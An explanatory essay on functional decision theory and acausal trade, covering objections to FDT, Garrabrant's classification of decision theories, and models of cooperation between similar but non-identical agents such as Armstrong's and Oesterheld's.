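*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define a "do" operator for logical facts. It starts from Parfit's hitchhiker, in which you are stranded in the desert and a driver will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her once you are there. Being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. In a logical graph, "I am in town" comes after "my algorithm pays", because being in town depends on what your algorithm does. But you are already in town when you decide whether to pay, so you see an effect of your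 decision before you make it. That can't happen in an ordinary causal graph.

The proposed operator therefore has three steps: forget any observations that depend on the output, cut the links leading into the output, and then set it. Forgetting makes you pay the driver, because you can then compare 999 for paying with 0 for refusing. The post leaves open whether to cut the incoming links. Suppose you prove early in life that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both, and that burning the money has no logical influence on your death. You burn the money if you leave the links in place, but not if you cut them.

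The operator needs a graph to work on, and nobody has a complete method for drawing one. One proposal in the post is to infer the arrows from which facts are probabilistically independent. But that works only while you are uncertain about the facts, so you would have to rewind your beliefs to before you knew them, and the post has no settled way to do that. Another proposal is to count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share parts. For now, you start with an intuitive guess at the graph, then check and revise it.

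This is a serious gap. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that a causal decision theorist could in principle learn a causal graph by running randomised experiments, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn a logical one. Under FDT, Ada should help if there is a strong enough link between her computation and Ben's choice, but the theory gives her no way to find out whether there is one.

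### Accepting less with open eyes

Someone who pays after seeing heads gives up $100 knowing that they will get nothing back. The philosopher William MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option that gets you the most whenever you know for certain what each option will get you. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if she expects you to leave the thousand when you see the million. Under FDT, you should leave the thousand even when you can see the million, although taking both boxes would certainly get you more.

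Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you would never be in that position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls such recommendations "insane". He replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you are already being blackmailed when you decide.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an argument from precommitment. Before the predictor fills the transparent boxes, causal and evidential decision theorists would both want to bind themselves to leaving the thousand. If the predictor is 99% accurate, someone who will leave it can expect $990,010, and someone who will take it can expect $11,000. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to perform it without being bound, as long as others can predict that you will.

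FDT's proponents accept that its agents will sometimes lose money by refusing blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000, and she threatens only people she expects to pay. If she mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the threat, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will lose the agent $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

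Schwarz thinks this calculation shows what kind of agent an engineer should build, not what a person holding the letter should do. The engineer could also build a causal decision theorist too proud to give in to blackmail. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. The precommitment argument depends on the assumption that a plan worth binding yourself to is still worth carrying out when you can no longer gain from it, which anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs denies.

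Another of Schwarz's cases is harder for FDT's defenders to dismiss. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They might call this problem unfair, but they admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

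Someone who accepts the precommitment argument must still answer Carlsmith's question about how far back to go. Paying in counterfactual mugging looks like an excellent plan from just before the coin toss. It looks worse from an earlier point, when you think you are as likely to meet a predictor who rewards refusing as one who rewards paying, because the two possible rewards cancel out and leave only the $100 cost. In the MIRI conversation, Abram Demski calls the choice of prior a basic problem for UDT and wonders whether realistic agents even have a prior, rather than a series of partly coherent beliefs. Demski considers it reasonable to think that updatelessness is doomed and that agents will need some other reason to pay.

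### Garrabrant's three axes

In the same conversation, Scott Garrabrant sorts decision theories by three questions. Does the agent evaluate an option by conditioning on it, as in EDT, or by imagining an intervention, as in CDT? Does it update on what it has observed? And does it think of itself as one physical body or as an algorithm that may be running in many?

| | Evaluates options by | Updates? | Sees itself as |
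|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | intervening | yes | a body |
| **EDT** | conditioning | yes | a body |
| **TDT** | intervening | yes | an algorithm |
| **UDT** | conditioning | no | an algorithm |
| **FDT** | intervening, as published | no | an algorithm |

FDT is in the second column partly because of how it was presented. Rob Bensinger, who also took part, says that the aim was to stay neutral between conditioning and intervening, but that interventions seemed easier to explain to philosophers. Dai preferred conditioning and, as Soares remembers it, declined to be a co-author partly for that reason. Garrabrant regards the algorithm question as the core of FDT. Demski says that almost everyone who has thought hard about that question gives the same answer, while the other two questions remain open. The people he has in mind mostly belong to one small community, so their agreement is less impressive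 than it sounds.

MacDermott and colleagues doubt that the third question matters to an evidential decision theorist, because evidence about what you will do is already evidence about what similar agents will do. So they combine the third question with the first and get six theories. One of these is an updateless form of CDT, which chooses a policy by its physical effects. It takes one box even when both are transparent, but it still defects against a twin, because one twin's policy doesn't physically cause the other's. Refusing to update is therefore not enough to make cooperation with a twin rational, and it isn't necessary either, since ordinary EDT recommends cooperating. Ada will never observe anything that depends on Ben's choice, so she could reject updatelessness, and the odd payments it requires, and still have a reason to trade.

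## From identical twins to different trading partners

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, your partner certainly exists, wants the same sort of thing as you and has the same two buttons to press. Ada can't assume any of this about Ben. He may not exist, he cares about music instead of forests, and the favour she wants from him differs from the one she can do for him. According to LessWrong's article, acausal trade goes beyond the ideas of Hofstadter and Drescher because the partners no longer have to be identical.

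Ada's original condition for helping combined two doubts that are now worth separating. Let e be the chance that a suitable partner exists. Let d be the dependence of his choice on hers: how much likelier he is to help if she helps than if she refuses, supposing he exists. As long as her choice doesn't change e, she should help only if

e × d × b > c

Suppose she still loses 1 by helping, but the trees are now worth only 3 to her, and she thinks there is an even chance that anyone like Ben exists. If d is 0.4, she can expect 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 in return, so she shouldn't help. If d is 0.8, she can expect 1.2, so she should. She breaks even when d is two-thirds, which by Lewis's measure means an average confidence of 83% that Ben's choice will match hers. If she were sure he existed, she would break even at 67%. If she put the chance that he exists, e, below a third, she shouldn't help even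 if she were certain that their choices would match.

Ben has to do the same calculation with his own numbers. If helping can't be worthwhile for him, he will refuse no matter what Ada does, and her d is zero. So each needs to think the trade worthwhile and expect the other to think so too. In a 2017 LessWrong series, Armstrong describes how this could fail. An agent might expect its best partners to be common but also expect them to conclude that agents like itself are rare.

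### Different goals and different favours

Acausal trade requires some difference in goals. If Ada and Ben both wanted forests everywhere, each would plant trees without needing anything in return. Carlsmith imagines that the authorities change your copy's values while making it, so that you want a flourishing utopia and it wants paperclips. He would still cooperate if the two choices were correlated closely enough and mutual cooperation were worth enough. Oesterheld points out that a decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue whatever goals it has, so agents with very different goals can decide in the same way.

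According to Oesterheld, founding an orchestra could be evidence that someone else will plant trees because correlations between people's actions depend on their reasons. If you see Anna hurt her right arm and bandage it with her left hand, and Bob then hurts his left arm, you expect him to bandage it with his right hand, not to copy Anna's movements or bandage her. Likewise, if Ada helps because helping is part of a good exchange, she should expect anyone who shares that reason to do whatever favour is available to them.

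This also explains why Ada can't get a better deal by making an exception for herself. Oesterheld gives the example of a player called Dennis, who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players don't share his reason for adopting that rule, but each has an analogous reason to make an exception for themselves, so Dennis's defection is evidence that they will defect too.

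FDT's counterfactual reasoning makes this case harder for it than for EDT. Ada and Ben are in different situations, so even if they run the same function, they give it different inputs. Setting its output for Ada's input needn't change its output for Ben's. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a post mainly about a different problem, suggests a remedy that resembles the "original position" of John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Each agent ignores which role it has and chooses one policy for both: "In Ada's position, found the orchestra; in Ben's position, plant the trees." Both agents now face the same choice between policies, so the game is symmetric and they choose the same one.

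Once you know your role, whether this is a good idea depends on the deal. In both rows below, Ada loses 1 from the orchestra and Ben gains 10. In the first row, Ben loses 4 from planting and Ada gains 6. In the second, he loses 12 and she gains 30.

| | Ada's net gain | Ben's net gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest forest** | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| **Enormous forest** | 29 | −2 | 13.5 |

Someone who had an even chance of being either person would prefer the enormous forest. But Ben knows that he is Ben, and planting it would leave him 2 worse off even if doing so guaranteed him an orchestra. The modest forest gives him a reason to trade. The only argument for planting the enormous one is that he would have agreed to it before he knew who he was.

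Armstrong compares such agreements to insurance sold too late. An agent who thinks about counterfactual mugging before the coin toss can profit from committing to pay, but nobody can make a commitment before they exist. Suppose a predictor tells you that you had a 50% chance of being born with radically different values. Armstrong sees no benefit in serving those values now. He allows exceptions if you might be a simulation negotiating before the real agent exists, or if a large network of agents might enforce the agreement. If people with the other values exist elsewhere, you may also be able to trade with them through ordinary acausal trade, which covers the modest forest but not the enormous one.

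Even when everyone can gain, asymmetry leaves them with a choice of bargains and no means of discussing it. In a game of Oesterheld's, three players who reason alike can send each other cake:

- Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla, and likes vanilla twice as much.
- Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much.
- Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both equally.

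If each player's less-liked flavour is worth 1 a cake, the three players start with cakes worth 3, 3 and 1 to them. Oesterheld gives a redistribution that raises these values to 5, 4 and 2. Giving player 2 both strawberry cakes and splitting the vanilla between the others would raise them to 4, 8 and 2, so everyone would again be better off than at the start. But if player 1 follows one plan and player 2 follows the other, the resulting distribution may match neither.

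Oesterheld's solution is for everyone to maximise the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities. The difficulty is choosing the weights. Multiplying all of player 2's utilities by 100 wouldn't change her choices, but it would make her utilities dominate the sum. So the players need to arrive at the same scale for comparing utilities as well as the same method, and similar reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will. Armstrong expects the agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to find the most partners, but to gain less from each.

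### Two approximations of one theory

The main argument of *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* is that FDT, as published, fails even in a symmetrical game, unless the players are exact copies. The post compares a counterfactual version, which intervenes on the function's output as the published theory does, with a conditional version, which treats that output as evidence. Exact copies cooperate under either version, but real agents differ:

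1. No real agent can work out exactly what the ideal theory recommends. It has to sample a few possible outcomes, estimate probabilities or fall back on rules of thumb.
2. Two agents will take different shortcuts, if only because one has more computing power. They therefore compute different functions.
3. Both functions are attempts to approximate the ideal theory, but neither is derived from the other. In a logical graph, arrows run from the ideal theory to each approximation, with none between the two.
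4. In the counterfactual version, setting your own function's output leaves your partner's unchanged. Defecting is then better whatever your partner does, so you defect.
5. In the conditional version, if your function returns "cooperate", that is evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and therefore that your partner's function will return "cooperate" too. If this evidence is strong enough, you cooperate.

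For example, suppose Ada and Ben each reach the ideal answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, and Ada begins with no idea whether the ideal answer is to help or refuse. If she finds herself helping, there is an 82% chance that Ben, if he exists, will help too (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If she finds herself refusing, the chance that he will help is 18%. So d is 0.64, just short of the two-thirds she needs. With 91% accuracy she would trade. In the counterfactual version, d is zero at any accuracy below 100%, the same value CDT gives her.

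In the conditional version, Ada's choice is evidence about Ben's only because she is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. If she knew, her choice would give her no further evidence about his, and d would be zero again. The post assumes that nothing screens off the evidence in this way, but an agent who had thought hard about the prisoner's dilemma might well have worked out what the theory recommends before choosing.

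The most obvious defense of the counterfactual version is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. The probability that they do would then replace d, so Ada would need it to exceed two-thirds. According to the post, this is hopeless, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference makes two functions distinct. Agents might converge on an especially natural approximation, but the match would still have to be exact, and the agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match the other. Approximations that were only similar would help only the conditional version.

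A better reply is that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and take shortcuts only in hard ones. The post's answer is that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. It defines a function as a complete table of situations and choices, so two agents whose tables differ in one entry are running different functions in every situation.

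This seems too strict. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators would both depend on the same sum even if one of them made mistakes in long division. A commenter on the post similarly objects that logical nodes are practical tools for modelling what happens when you decide, and that different agents may reasonably draw them differently. An FDT agent could then use one node for two slightly different reasoners. But that makes the lack of a method for drawing logical graphs matter even more, since whether Ada helps Ben would depend on how finely her graph distinguished between reasoners.

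The post also considers an agent that pretends to run the ideal theory because that theory lies upstream of its partner's approximation. It argues that this fails because, if both agents pretend, each expects the other to cooperate because of the pretence, sees a chance to take advantage, and defects. According to the post, nobody has formalised this kind of reasoning, so its conclusion is tentative.

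The post also concedes that the conditional version is not guaranteed to succeed. Agents might start with a few simple principles, rather than an ideal theory, and refine them as they become more capable. Their choices could then be only weakly correlated. Many people also think the counterfactual version gives the right answer in Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion problem, where the two versions also disagree. The post concludes that the conditional version is the better choice if the goal is an agent that reliably cooperates with similar but not identical opponents.

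A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* raises a related problem. A predictor asks two skilled people each to design an AI. The AIs first face problems such as Newcomb's and counterfactual mugging on their own, and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden. Each designer wants only to maximise their own AI's total score. The problem is whether the AIs will cooperate.

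The commenter assumes that the designers would themselves defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If so, they should make their AIs defect too, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless program. A follow-up comment proposes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do" to avoid the exception. An AI following this rule imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write down the best response to every possible input, and gives the response for the input it received. It pays in counterfactual mugging and defects against the other AI. The commenter didn't know how this rule related to the updateless one.

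On these assumptions the answer seems to be no. Giving both AIs a cooperative decision theory doesn't help if either designer can secretly add an exception, so the dependence between the AIs can be no more secure than the dependence between the designers. The designers would have a reason to leave the exception out if each one's decision to add it were strong evidence that the other would too, but people who thought that way would not have been defectors in the first place.

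### Looking for partners in practice

Carlsmith is sure that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself, but much less sure about anyone else. Suppose you live on an isolated island and want people elsewhere to vote. Your own vote can't cause them to, but if they were all copies of you with the same inputs, voting would be an excellent way to raise turnout. Real voters, though, mostly vote for ordinary reasons. Carlsmith credits Demski with the point that the more your decision rests on unusual decision theory, the less it correlates with the decisions of people who don't think about decision theory. You might raise turnout among decision theorists, but there aren't many of them. Carlsmith adds that ordinary voters could be using a rough version of the same reasoning without knowing it, so the strength of the correlation is an open empirical question.

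Carlsmith's other case is about prison camps in the First World War. You read about a camp and hope that the guards were as kind as the historical evidence allows. You and the guards are all human, with similar genes and perhaps vaguely similar ways of deciding. Carlsmith asks whether this gives you a weak reason to be kinder today. One response is that the correlation is far too small. He expects others to object to the idea of trying to improve the past, however strong the correlation. His practical advice is to avoid actions that look stupid by normal standards, especially in everyday situations that common sense handles well.

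Uncertainty about whether partners exist reduces the expected profit from acausal trade more than proportionally. Armstrong's basic model puts each agent in a separate room, where it can give up some of its own utility to increase that of agents in other rooms, who may or may not exist. Suppose Ada and Ben can each give up x²/2 of their own utility to do a favour worth x to the other. If they are sure that the other exists and will match their choice, each does a favour of size 1, gives up 1/2 and makes a profit of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists only with probability e, a favour of size x brings an expected return of e × x, so the best size is e and the expected profit is e²/2. Halving the probability that a partner exists therefore cuts the expected profit to a quarter, because the partner is less likely to exist and does a smaller favour if it does. Armstrong calls this the "double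 decrease". Imperfect dependence has the same effect. If e is 0.5 and the dependence, d, is 0.8, the expected profit falls from 0.5 to 0.08.

Some goals are also much easier to trade over than others. Armstrong's ideal case is a trade between one agent who likes staples and another who likes green things, since both can make green staples with almost no extra resources. Agents who want as much of something as possible are easy to help, because an extra one anywhere counts. Agents who care about the average quality of something across the universe are much harder to help, because extra examples may lower the average. If two agents want opposite things, the most each can offer may be not to interfere with the other's goal.

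Unusual agents do worst in acausal trade. A distant partner can't discover that you exist, so it can only respond to its estimate of which kinds of agents are likely to exist. If you are unusual, few agents will do favours for you, and your own choice will make little difference to how they treat anyone. Armstrong concludes that you may then do best not to trade, and that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade at all.

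Oesterheld hopes to overcome weak dependence with numbers. If the universe is large enough, or there are many universes, it probably contains a vast number of agents who think about these problems roughly as we do but want different things. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left to reduce where you live. You could reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or build a society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has made her world about as interesting as it can be and could now easily relieve a lot of suffering. If you help agents like her, it is more likely that agents like her help you. Oesterheld accepts that 99.99% of agents may not correlate with you at all. But if your cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10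 million more cooperators. Agents don't have to help the particular agents who helped them. In practice, he recommends promoting moral reflection, pluralism and ordinary cooperation, and making sure that our descendants can do the rest. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the research, says in its *Overview* that the topic is not currently one of its priorities.

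Having more agents to trade with increases your expected gain only if many agents share each set of values, so that someone who wants less suffering benefits whenever a distant agent reduces it. If every agent had unique goals and did one favour for an agent chosen at random, adding a billion agents would add a billion favours but also a billion possible recipients, so the number of favours you could expect would stay the same.

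Critics in a 2026 online discussion raised a more basic objection, that Ada can't study Ben and can only imagine possible partners. There are far too many of these for even a superintelligence to model one by one. The fraction who want any particular favour may be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, and about as many may want the opposite, such as silence instead of an orchestra. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, since other possible gods may reward different things.

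If the opposing partners balance exactly, the expected gain from any favour is zero and Ada should do nothing. This objection is convincing against anyone who claims to know of one particular partner with one peculiar demand, but it is weaker against Oesterheld, who needs only some goals to be more common than their opposites. Evolution, for example, probably produces more creatures that care about their offspring's survival than creatures that want their offspring dead. But such evidence supports only broad favours, such as preserving things that many kinds of mind would value, and Ada couldn't infer from it that Ben wants an orchestra. Carlsmith suspects that any attempt to cooperate across the universe with our present understanding will look badly misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind it is right.
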